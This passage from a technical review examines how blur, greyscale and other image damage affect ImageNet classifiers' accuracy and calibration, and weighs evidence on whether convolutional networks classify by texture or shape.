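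- Defocus blur imitates a lens that is out of focus.
- Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass.
- Motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera.
- Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object.

Hendrycks and Dietterich put Gaussian blur in an extra set of corruptions, meant for tuning models before the main test, rather than among the 15 in the main test. An ImageNet-C "blur" score is therefore usually not a Gaussian blur score. Defocus blur is the closest of the main test's blurs to Gaussian blur, because it also spreads each point equally in all directions. The paper gives severity only as levels 1 to 5, without sigmas, so its scores cannot be placed on the scale of cycles per image.

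Hendrycks and Dietterich report errors relative to AlexNet's. Multiplying these by AlexNet's average errors gives ordinary error rates, which the first two columns below show as accuracies. The other columns come from more recent papers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes scores for AlexNet and for a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes scores for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50 that keeps adjusting its weights as the test images arrive. The last column shows the results of their own method, with images in shuffled order. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

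| Blur | AlexNet, 2019 | ResNet-50, 2019 | AlexNet, 2025 | DINO ResNet-50, 2025 | CLIP, 2026 | Self-adjusting ResNet-50, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 18 | 39 | 9 | 40 | 24 | 34 |
| Glass | 17 | 27 | 10 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Motion | 21 | 39 | 13 | 39 | 25 | 42 |
| Zoom | 20 | 36 | 16 | 41 | 27 | 46 |
| Gaussian (extra set) | 21 | – | 11 | 42 | – | – |

The 2019 figures are averages over all five severities. AlexNet scored much lower in the 2025 study, so the two tests probably used different mixes of severities. Studies of self-adjusting models usually report only the highest severity, which would also help explain CLIP's low scores. We therefore can't conclude from this table that CLIP copes with blur worse than a 2019 ResNet-50.

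Comparisons within one study are more useful. In the 2019 results, defocus blur lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 38 or 39 points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich made such comparisons across all kinds of damage and concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. But ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its accuracy under defocus blur, 51% of its original 76.1%, while AlexNet kept 32% of its original 56.5%. Neither the drop in points nor the share retained is obviously the right measure.

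Of the four blurs, glass blur hurt ResNet-50 the most, and the model kept only 35% of its accuracy. But in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowered a large pretrained model's ImageNet accuracy by only 9.4%. It is hard to predict how much a type of blur will lower accuracy without knowing its strength.

### Current networks at sigma 2

The most useful recent figures for Gaussian blur itself come from Jiang and colleagues, who tested ten networks in 2026 on 224-pixel images blurred with an 11-pixel kernel and a sigma of 2 pixels. This blur halves contrast at 21 cycles per image. As in their greyscale test, they scored answers on 16 broad categories.

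| Network | Accuracy retained under blur |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 73.1% |
| Swin (transformer) | 79.5% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 85.2% |
| BEiTv2 (transformer) | 86.6% |
| DeiT3 (transformer) | 93.5% |

With this blur, the convolutional networks retained 68% of their accuracy on average and the transformers 84%. On greyscale images they retained an average of 91% and 96%, so both groups lost roughly four times as much accuracy from this blur as from the removal of colour.

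A newer convolutional design did not by itself help. ConvNeXt, a 2022 redesign of the ResNet that borrows several features from transformers, retained only 0.3 points more than ResNet-50. With 800 test images, that gap could easily be chance. InceptionV3, about six years older than ConvNeXt, did slightly better than both.

ConvNeXt did have an advantage in the bilateral-filter test by Burgert and colleagues, where it retained 91% of its accuracy, compared with 80% for ResNet-50 with basic training and 87% with modern training. That filter preserves the strong edges that Gaussian blur smears. ConvNeXt may be better at using clear edges once surface detail is gone, which would not help when the edges are blurred too. This is only a guess, because the two studies may have used different photographs and different trained versions of the networks.

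DeiT3's training probably explains much of its high score, since its published recipe includes both greyscale and Gaussian-blurred images. ViT, which has much the same architecture but a different training recipe, retained 20 points less than DeiT3 and also less than EfficientNet. The results therefore do not show that transformers resist blur because of their design. Any advantage they have may also not carry over to other kinds of image. In the study of tissue cells, transformers were the most accurate networks on both sharp and blurred images, but they also lost the most accuracy as blur increased. Design may still matter, since *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests of 84 CLIP models in which the architecture of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

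The radius 6 disk at scale 256 is about as strong a blur as sigma 2 on a 224-pixel image. At about that strength, the 2016 ResNet retained 83% of its accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 retained 64%. But the older test allowed five answers per photograph and used different images, so the gap does not show that ResNets have become more sensitive to blur.

### What small and large kernels test

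The table shows how much contrast remains at the centre of the cat's eye after blurring with the default sigma for each of four kernel sizes. The cat is the one from the earlier examples, in a 224-pixel image, and its eye is assumed to be 8 pixels across.

| Kernel | Default sigma | Halving frequency (cycles per image) | Strands of fur left | Tabby stripes left | Contrast of the eye left | Width of a blurred edge |
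|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 1.1 | 38 | 22% | 91% | nearly 100% | 3 pixels |
| 11 pixels | 2 | 21 | 0.7% | 73% | 86% | 5 pixels |
| 31 pixels | 5 | 8.4 | 0% | 15% | 27% | 13 pixels |
| 61 pixels | 9.5 | 4.4 | 0% | 0.1% | 8% | 24 pixels |

The two smaller kernels remove most or all of the fine strands in the fur but leave the eyes, ears and outline recognisable. A drop in accuracy with these kernels could well mean that the network was using fine surface detail, but it doesn't prove this. Blur also softens edges, and a network trained on sharp images may respond badly to soft ones.

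A network that loses little accuracy under light blur may still rely on texture. At sigma 2, the tabby's stripes keep 73% of their amplitude, so a network could still recognise the cat by them. Light blur therefore tests reliance on fine texture much better than reliance on coarse texture. Burgert and colleagues used only light blur in the side test where they varied the kernel. The halving frequency ranged from 64 cycles for the weakest blur to 18 for the strongest, which had a 15-pixel kernel.

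The two larger kernels remove much more than texture. At sigma 5 the cat's eye has lost nearly three quarters of its contrast, and at sigma 9.5 an edge is as wide as the cat's ear. A classifier that relied entirely on local shape would also fail on these images, and one that relied on the exact outline might too. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025), researchers blurred images to make the correct class uncertain, using a 61-pixel kernel with increasing sigma on images typically 224 pixels wide. They say even a human expert would struggle to name the class in their most blurred example.

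Most of VGG-16's drop in accuracy occurred under heavy blur. At scale 256, its accuracy fell by 73 points between sharp photographs and sigma 8. It had lost only 18 of those points by 23 cycles per image, where fine surface detail is already badly weakened. It lost another 45 between 18 and 9 cycles, where eyes, ears and other small parts also fade. The very low accuracies under heavy blur are therefore poor evidence that the network relied on texture.

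## What happens to the classifier's confidence

Accuracy doesn't change as long as the correct class still has the highest probability. A network might give "tabby" a probability of 0.95 on a sharp photograph of a tabby cat, but 0.40 on a blurred copy, where "Egyptian cat" comes second with 0.30. Both answers count as correct, although confidence fell by more than half.

Confidence also separates uncertain errors from confident ones. A network might label the blurred cat a toy poodle with a probability of 0.15, which means it gives no class a high probability, or with a probability of 0.95. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, produced an extreme case of confident error. They gave NASNetAlarge, a large convolutional network, images made only of randomly placed black and white pixels. It classified every one as a window screen, with higher confidence overall than on ordinary photographs.

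### Calibration error

In a well-calibrated network, confidence matches the rate of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more images:

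ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9, and it gets 48 (80%) right. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.5, and it gets 22 (55%) right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

This network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Calibration error counts both, but they partly cancel when we compare only average confidence (0.74) with overall accuracy (0.70).

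A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by ignoring the image and always giving each class its overall frequency. On ImageNet, such a classifier would have a confidence of 0.1% and be right 0.1% of the time.

### How blur changes the spread of confidence

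Sun and Lampert wanted to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a network receives images unlike those it learned from. They recorded each network's confidence on 50,000 ordinary photographs, then compared new batches with this record using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the confidence level where the shares of images scoring below it differ most. For example, if 40% of the ordinary photographs score below 0.8 but 50% of the new batch do, the gap at that level is 10 percentage points. With a batch of 1,000 images, a gap of more than 5.1 points at any level raises an alarm, which happens with only 1% of batches of ordinary photographs.

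For the blur test, they applied Gaussian filters with sigma from 1 to 10 to 100,000 ImageNet test photographs and ran five convolutional networks on the results. They call sigma a "variance", but it is probably a standard deviation, because their formula for added noise uses the same symbol for one. They don't give the size of the images they blurred, so we can't determine the halving frequency for each sigma.

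Even weak blur noticeably changed the distribution of confidence scores. SqueezeNet, ResNet50 and VGG19 had a strong peak of scores at or near 1, which shrank under blur. The test detected blur reliably in all five networks. A smaller peak would normally lower mean confidence too, but Sun and Lampert show the mean only as a line on their graphs, without numbers.

The networks' confidence scores differed even on unaltered photographs. VGG19's scores bunched near 1, while the scores of MobileNet25, a small network suited to phones, were spread more evenly. NASNetAlarge's peaked around 0.9, possibly because it was trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. A confidence of 0.9 can be typical of one network and low for another, so each network's scores on blurred images should be compared with its own scores on sharp ones.

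Confidence doesn't always fall on unfamiliar images. All five networks were more confident on photographs of bobcats, which are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

### Probability and entropy in the 2016 blur studies

Dodge and Karam reported the probability that each of their four networks gave to the correct class for a few example photographs. This probability fell as image quality fell, for blur and every other distortion they tried. But it measures a network's confidence only when the network classifies the image correctly. If "Persian cat" drops from 0.90 to 0.05 while "toy poodle" rises to 0.85, the network is almost as confident as before. The examples therefore don't show whether the networks became less confident.

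Vasiljevic and colleagues measured uncertainty across ImageNet's whole validation set. They used entropy, which summarises how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy (H) is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally likely classes that would produce the same uncertainty. The table shows this number for VGG-16 before and after extra training on a mix of sharp and blurred photographs. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice. The figures are for disk blur, not Gaussian blur.

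| Images | Entropy, original network | Equally likely classes | Entropy, after training on blur | Equally likely classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 1.18 | 3.3 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Disk, radius 4 | 2.61 | 14 | 1.36 | 3.9 |
| Disk, radius 8 | 3.80 | 45 | 1.66 | 5.2 |

At a blur radius of 4, the original network kept 90% of its top-5 accuracy, but its uncertainty grew from the equivalent of about 3 classes to about 14. Top-5 accuracy doesn't capture much of this change, because the correct class can lose most of its probability and still be among the first five. At radius 8, the correct class often drops out of the top five. In one example, it fell from first place to sixth, and the new first choice also had a low probability.

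Vasiljevic and colleagues also report cross-entropy, which normally means the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In a perfectly calibrated network, it equals the average entropy. The original VGG-16 had cross-entropies of 1.21, 2.65 and 3.87 on the three sets of images, each within 2% of the entropy. They don't state whether they computed these values from the correct labels. If they did, VGG-16's confidence fell at about the same rate as its accuracy. The match doesn't prove good calibration, because overconfidence on some images could offset underconfidence on others.

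### Calibration in older and newer networks

Ovadia and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 16 kinds of image corruption from ImageNet-C, each at five levels of severity, and found that its calibration generally worsened as severity increased. The median calibration error across the corrupted sets was 0.102, and a quarter of the sets had an error of about 0.164 or more.

They also tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a network's scores by a constant T before the softmax. If three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1, the first class gets a probability of 0.84 without scaling and 0.63 with T = 2. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose T using ordinary photographs, and the correction worked less well on damaged ones, where the median error was still 0.072. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks reduced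 it to 0.032.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks, ResNet-50 and two transformers, with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Averaged over 19 kinds of image damage, calibration error rose with severity in the older networks, as in the 2019 study, but fell in the newer ones.

The newer networks are underconfident on ordinary photographs. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of them correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. Damaging the images usually lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which narrows the gap between the two. In a hypothetical example, blur lowers a network's accuracy from 86% to 62% and its average confidence from 77% to 60%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, although the network makes far more mistakes.

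The same mechanism can make temperature scaling harmful. If a correction raises confidence by 9 points on both sharp and blurred images, the example network's average confidence matches its accuracy on sharp images but is 7 points too high on blurred ones. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) report calibration errors that fit this pattern. They gave each test photograph one randomly chosen kind of damage at the highest severity.

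| Network | Correction | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | None | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-152 | Temperature scaling | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | None | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 |

ResNet-152 is an older design, so the effect doesn't require a recent architecture. Hekler and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when they retrained networks on photographs of skin lesions, where damaging the images raised the calibration error of every network they tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the large sets of similar images used in pretraining matter more than the architecture.

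These numbers are averages over blur, noise, weather effects and other damage, so they don't show how well any of these networks stays calibrated under blur alone. Hekler and colleagues show results for individual kinds of damage only as graphs. The averages also don't cover greyscale, which is not one of ImageNet-C's conditions. The closest colour experiment is by Sun and Lampert, who swapped the red and blue channels, which leaves colour in the image. The swap changed the spread of confidence enough for their test to detect it with moderately large batches.

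### Two ways of scoring the same answers

Burgert and colleagues' two scoring rules give indirect evidence about confidence under greyscale. Under their main rule, an answer is correct only if the right category has a summed probability above 0.5, while under the other the right category only has to score highest. If a filtered cat photograph gives "cat" 0.45 and no other category more than 0.20, the answer is wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

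The table shows Burgert and colleagues' results for their ResNet-50 with basic training. They label the figures for altered images as accuracies, but the threshold figures match the retained accuracies they report elsewhere. If we treat both columns as retained accuracy, we can estimate how many of the 800 photographs pass only under the top-answer rule.

| Alteration | Retained, 0.5 threshold | Retained, top answer | Extra photographs accepted |
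|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (95.4% accuracy) | 100% (96.2% accuracy) | 6 |
| Greyscale | 92.4% | 94.4% | 21 |
| Bilateral filter | 79.5% | 84.0% | 40 |
| Tiles shuffled, 3 by 3 | 83.2% | 88.0% | 42 |
| Tiles shuffled, 6 by 6 | 27.6% | 36.1% | 67 |

With the bilateral filter, for example, the two accuracies are 0.795 × 95.4% = 75.8% and 0.840 × 96.2% = 80.8%. The 5-point difference amounts to 40 photographs in which the right category probably still came first, but with half the total probability or less. Greyscale produced about half as many such cases, and unaltered photographs produced hardly any. Burgert and colleagues don't make clear whether the top-answer rule compares single classes or category sums. If it compares single classes, these counts are net differences.

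Roughly a quarter of the loss under greyscale, and slightly less under the bilateral filter, therefore comes from the threshold. The alterations rank in the same order under both rules, with shuffling small tiles doing the most harm. The threshold can matter more for other networks. It accounts for about half of ConvNeXtV2's greyscale loss, perhaps because a fixed threshold lowers an underconfident network's score more. Hekler and colleagues found the related ConvNeXt to be underconfident.

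Both rules miss many changes in confidence. If the classifier's confidence in a photograph's category falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the photograph still counts as correct under either rule. Such cases could be common, because Burgert and colleagues favoured photographs with high initial confidence.

### Why lower confidence does not identify the missing cue

A fall in confidence means that the image points less clearly to one class for the network. It doesn't show which cue was lost, because very different changes have the same effect. Sun and Lampert found that noise, dead pixels and wrong exposure also made high confidence scores less common, at least when the change was strong enough. Halving a photograph's brightness was enough for every network except NASNetAlarge, although darkening leaves outlines and surface patterns in place. In Burgert and colleagues' test, shuffling tiles pushed more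 correct answers below the threshold than the bilateral filter did, even though shuffling keeps the texture inside each tile.

The size of the drop in confidence is also a poor guide to the cues a network uses. It depends partly on how the network converts scores into probabilities, which temperature scaling can change without altering the features the network uses. It also depends on training. After extra training, VGG-16's uncertainty on the same photographs, blurred at radius 8, fell from the equivalent of 45 classes to about 5.

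## The case that these networks classify mainly by texture

Blur reduces the networks' accuracy much more than greyscale does, so they must depend on something that blur removes and greyscale keeps. Fine texture, such as that of fur, bark or brickwork, is one such feature, and Dodge and Karam suggested in 2016 that blur reduces accuracy by removing textures.

Small contours also fit the description, so the argument needs support from other experiments. Most of that support comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), who compared four ImageNet-trained networks with people in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They claim that texture matters more than global shape when these networks recognise objects. They define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so that any patch resembles any other. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's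 three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. Under these definitions, a dense crowd of bottles counts as a texture, although a single bottle does not.

### Why texture could be enough

In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as "shape at a fine scale". The article gives two reasons why networks would learn texture easily. The first is that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary. An object 100 pixels square, for example, covers 10,000 pixels, but only about 400 of them are on its boundary. The second is that a network's first layers already detect small lines and edges.

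Texture also carries a lot of information about the class. A standard way to describe an image's texture is the Gram matrix, which multiplies the responses of two filters, i and j, at each position x and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ Fᵢ(x) · Fⱼ(x)

A Gram matrix sums over all positions in an image, so it records which features occur together but not where. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Gatys and colleagues that a linear classifier using only Gram matrices was almost as accurate as the original network. However, filters in the deeper layers respond to large regions, so a Gram matrix can still contain information about whole object parts.

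Brendel and Bethge (2019) limited the size of the regions directly, in *Approximating CNNs with bag-of-local-features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. Their BagNets are modified ResNet-50s that score each small patch of a photograph separately and then average the scores, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect. A BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 86.4% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224 by 224 photograph, and 70.0% with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

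The BagNets show that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without global shape, but an ordinary ResNet-50 may work differently, since it can combine distant regions. The 33-pixel BagNet could also be using local shape, because a patch that size can contain a cat's ear. The 9-pixel version is better evidence for texture, because few object parts fit inside its patches.

### Objects without colour, surface or outline

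Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks and people on 160 photographs of objects against a white background, ten for each of the 16 everyday categories. They made three altered versions of each photograph: a greyscale image, a black silhouette, and a line drawing produced by an edge detector. They also used 48 photographs of textures, three per category, which were mostly close-ups of skin or fur for animals and many copies of the object side by side for manufactured objects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

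| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Textures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The networks scored perfectly on the original photographs and the textures because Geirhos and colleagues replaced any picture that at least one of the four networks got wrong, to make the later experiment easier to interpret. This selection also favours the networks on greyscale images, since the originals were easy for them.

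The images were not selected to produce the low scores on silhouettes and edges. The edge result is especially relevant to blur because Geirhos and colleagues smoothed each greyscale photograph with a Gaussian filter of sigma 2 before extracting the edges. People recognised 87% of the resulting drawings, while ResNet-50 recognised 18%. The contours that survive this much blur are therefore enough for a person to name most of the objects.

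Even so, Geirhos and colleagues did not base their argument on these images. Networks often fail on pictures that look very different from their training photographs, and ImageNet contains few silhouettes or line drawings. ResNet-50 might do badly on a drawing because it can't use contours, or because few of its training images resembled thin lines on an empty background. ResNet-50 was also the best of the four networks on silhouettes and the worst on edges, which suggests that the two tests don't measure a single ability to use shape.

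### The cue-conflict test

To avoid this problem, Geirhos and colleagues made images that look more like photographs but have the shape of one class and the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to bring a network's responses closer to those for an object photograph, preserving the object's layout. The same adjustments also bring the Gram matrices closer to those of a texture photograph, adding its colours and surface patterns. Combining a photograph of a cat with one of elephant skin produces a cat-shaped figure with grey, wrinkled skin.

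The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They left out the 80 images in which both cues came from the same category, since these cues did not conflict. Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The researchers told them to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.

The usual score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

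shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next two predictions were the indri, a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and the black swan at 9.6%. None of the three was a cat, although the same network had classified the original photograph as a tabby.

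Geirhos and colleagues repeated the test with other instructions. People told to ignore the textures gave almost the same answers as before, and people told to ignore the shapes still gave many answers based on shape. A very deep network, a very wide one and a very small one all classified mainly by texture, as did a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

### Training a network to prefer shape

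Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the preference for texture comes from the convolutional design or from the training photographs. They built Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. One cat might be redrawn in the style of a Van Gogh and another in that of a watercolour, so surface patterns no longer help to identify the class. They used a different style-transfer method from the one that made the test images, so that the network could not score well just by learning the quirks of a single method.

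After training on stylised images, a ResNet-50 chose the shape category in 81% of its matching decisions, up from 22%. Its top-5 accuracy on stylised images was 79.0%, compared with 16.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% even after training on stylised images, which suggests that very local patterns are of little use for classifying them.

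The network's design did not change, so convolutional networks can learn to prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes from ImageNet, because training does little to make a network learn other cues if texture is enough to get the right answers.

### Silhouettes filled with another object's texture

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used a simpler method to make images whose shape and texture conflict. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled each with the surface of a different object. They tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, on these images.

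VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. Its first five choices included the shape's class for 8 images and the texture's class for 7, but for most images they included neither. Shape seemed to have some influence for manufactured objects but little or none for animals. With so few matching answers, the experiment can't establish a preference for either cue, but it doesn't reproduce the strong texture preference that VGG-16 showed in the cue-conflict test.

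Baker and colleagues' last experiment separated global from local shape. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but preserved its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for the intact shapes. When they altered the local contours but kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. These results are strong evidence against reliance on global shape, but not evidence for reliance on texture, because the features the networks depended on were pieces of contour. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks use some local shape.

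Silhouettes also leave out much of an object's shape. In the 2026 conference presentation *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues still describe networks as more biased towards texture than people are. But they point out that many tests use only the outer contour, although inner contours and shading also convey shape.

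### Textures in ordinary photographs

Images with conflicting shape and texture are artificial, and a cat with elephant skin may not reveal much about how a network classifies an ordinary cat. *Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) therefore looks for effects of texture in unaltered photographs.

They began with synthetic images of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, woven or honeycombed, and recorded which ImageNet class the network assigned to each image. From these counts they computed a score for every pair of a texture i and a class j:

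TAVᵢⱼ = PTᵢⱼ · (1 − THᵢ) · POᵢⱼ · (1 − OHⱼ)

PT is the share of the texture's images that the network assigns to the class, and PO is the share of images assigned to the class that have this texture. If the network classifies 60 of 100 striped images as zebras, along with 15 images of other textures, PT is 0.6 and PO is 60/75, or 0.8. TH and OH are entropies that lower the score when the network spreads a texture's images over many classes or assigns images of many textures to the same class.

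More than 25,000 texture images received an object label with over 96% confidence. Texture alone can therefore produce a confident label, but the network had no "none of these" option. Sun and Lampert's network also labelled random black and white pixels as a window screen with high confidence, which is weak evidence of how it recognises real window screens.

Hoak and colleagues assigned a texture to each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Accuracy differed by up to 66%, and confidence by up to 40%, between photographs with the dominant texture for their class and photographs with other textures. They also examined ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify confidently. Over 90% of these had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class.

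These figures would be stronger evidence if the textures had been identified independently of the network. Hoak and colleagues compared the network's output probabilities for each photograph with its typical outputs for each texture, and chose the closest match. If the network misclassifies a photograph of a snake as a honeycomb, its output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method is likely to label the photograph "honeycombed" whatever the snake looks like. Misclassified photographs therefore tend to be assigned a texture associated with the wrong class, and the method itself produces some of the 66% gap. This problem affects the ImageNet-A result even more, because ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen for being misclassified.

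Hoak and colleagues checked the labels with ten graduate students, who each viewed 200 photographs and picked the best of four textures. The students agreed with the method over 90% of the time for hairy and fluffy textures but only 13% of the time for cobwebbed ones, where guessing would give 25%. The labels are therefore good for some textures, but in a fairer test, people would label the textures before anyone looked at the network's answers.

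### Is the preference built into convolution?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) disagrees with Geirhos and colleagues about the cause of the preference for texture, and attributes it to the architecture. Convolutional filters cover small regions, which favours local patterns, and pooling discards the exact positions that define a global shape. On this view, more data or different training images can change a network's answers without enabling it to recognise global shape, and the preference for texture returns when the images change.

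Kayyam's experiment uses images of 28 by 28 pixels in two classes. One class contains squares filled with a grating of parallel lines, and the other contains circles filled with dots. Either cue alone is enough to solve the training task. The objects vary in size and position, so location gives nothing away. Kayyam trained four kinds of model from scratch on 5,000 images:

- a convolutional network;
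- a sparse convolutional network, in which only a limited number of units can be active;
- a vision transformer;
- a multilayer perceptron, an older design with no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours.

The 2,000 test images came in four versions: both cues as in training, the cues swapped, texture only and shape only. All the models were almost perfect when the cues agreed. When the cues were swapped, predictions followed the texture, and accuracy measured by shape fell sharply. The models also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so here the conflict test and the suppression test both indicated greater reliance on texture. The sparse network used shape more than the ordinary one did, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, two standard sets of small images of digits and clothes.

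This result may be weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers. A network can learn to tell two patterns apart from 5,000 tiny drawings without developing the features it would need to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Texture may also be easier to learn than shape in these drawings. At this size a small circle and a small square differ mainly in a few pixels at the corners, while dots and lines differ across the whole surface, so any learner might pick up the texture first.

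The multilayer perceptron is another problem for Kayyam's explanation. It has no convolution or pooling, yet it also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. This suggests that the preference for texture comes from the images, or from the way training favours easy cues, at least as much as from convolution. The rise in shape answers from 22% to 81% in Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 also suggests this, as does Hermann and colleagues' finding that data augmentation can substantially change the preference. Kayyam could reply that neither result proves an understanding of global shape. According to the abstract of *Position*, evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments. But this reply also weakens the case for texture, since a network that relies on fragments of contour is using local shape.

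### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict test remains the main evidence for the texture view, and Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to it. The first is that the texture cue also includes colour and pieces of shape, as in an image that combines a boat with a "chair texture" made of recognisable parts of chairs.

This objection is largely right. Eleven of the 16 categories are manufactured objects, and Geirhos and colleagues typically represented their textures with pictures of many copies of the object. So in up to 69% of the images with conflicting cues, a "texture" answer might mean that the network recognised small bottles, clocks or keys. Geirhos and colleagues were open about this, and their definition of texture allows it, but a reader who takes texture to mean fur or brick will misinterpret the 78% figure for ResNet-50. Kim and colleagues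 found a related problem with the shape cue. Across classes, networks' accuracy on that cue correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the test may not measure the use of global shape well.

Burgert and colleagues' second objection is that style transfer spreads the texture across the whole picture, background included, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that averages over all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class. Doshi, Fel and colleagues tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) by removing the texture from the background and leaving it on the object. This shifted ordinary networks towards shape about as much as training on stylised images had shifted networks on the standard test.

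This is a serious problem because the networks had not changed. The measured preference depends heavily on how much of the image the texture covers. Geirhos and colleagues had already seen signs of this in a control experiment with textured silhouettes on a white background, where the networks' preference for texture was weaker but still present. People still preferred shape in that experiment.

The third objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 categories, which may have led them to look for outlines. Burgert and colleagues used an alphabetical grid of class names instead, but their study had no conflicting images, so its results can't show how much the icons mattered. The icons could have inflated the 95.9% figure for people, but they can't have affected the networks' results, because the networks never saw them.

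Kim and colleagues first object that cue-conflict images are hard to recognise. When they asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in such images, the participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. The participants also agreed with one another much less about the textures than about the shapes, scoring 0.29 and 0.73 respectively on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In one image, a texture of clocks completely hides the shape of a bear.

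The weak textures could also explain the people's answers, since someone who can't identify the texture will naturally answer with the shape, even when told to ignore the shape. But weak textures don't explain why the networks gave so many texture answers. If anything, they make the contrast more striking, because the networks often detected textures that people missed and failed to name shapes that most people could see.

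Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names them in 80% and 20%, although the second recognises both cues ten times as often. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* gives the more extreme example of a network with one correct shape answer and no correct texture answers, which would have a shape bias of 100%. A network's shape bias can also rise just because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

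The set of permitted labels affects the ratio too. Kim and colleagues' average figures for convolutional networks give a shape bias of about 16% when all ImageNet labels are allowed and 40% with restricted labels, so the networks favour texture in both cases.

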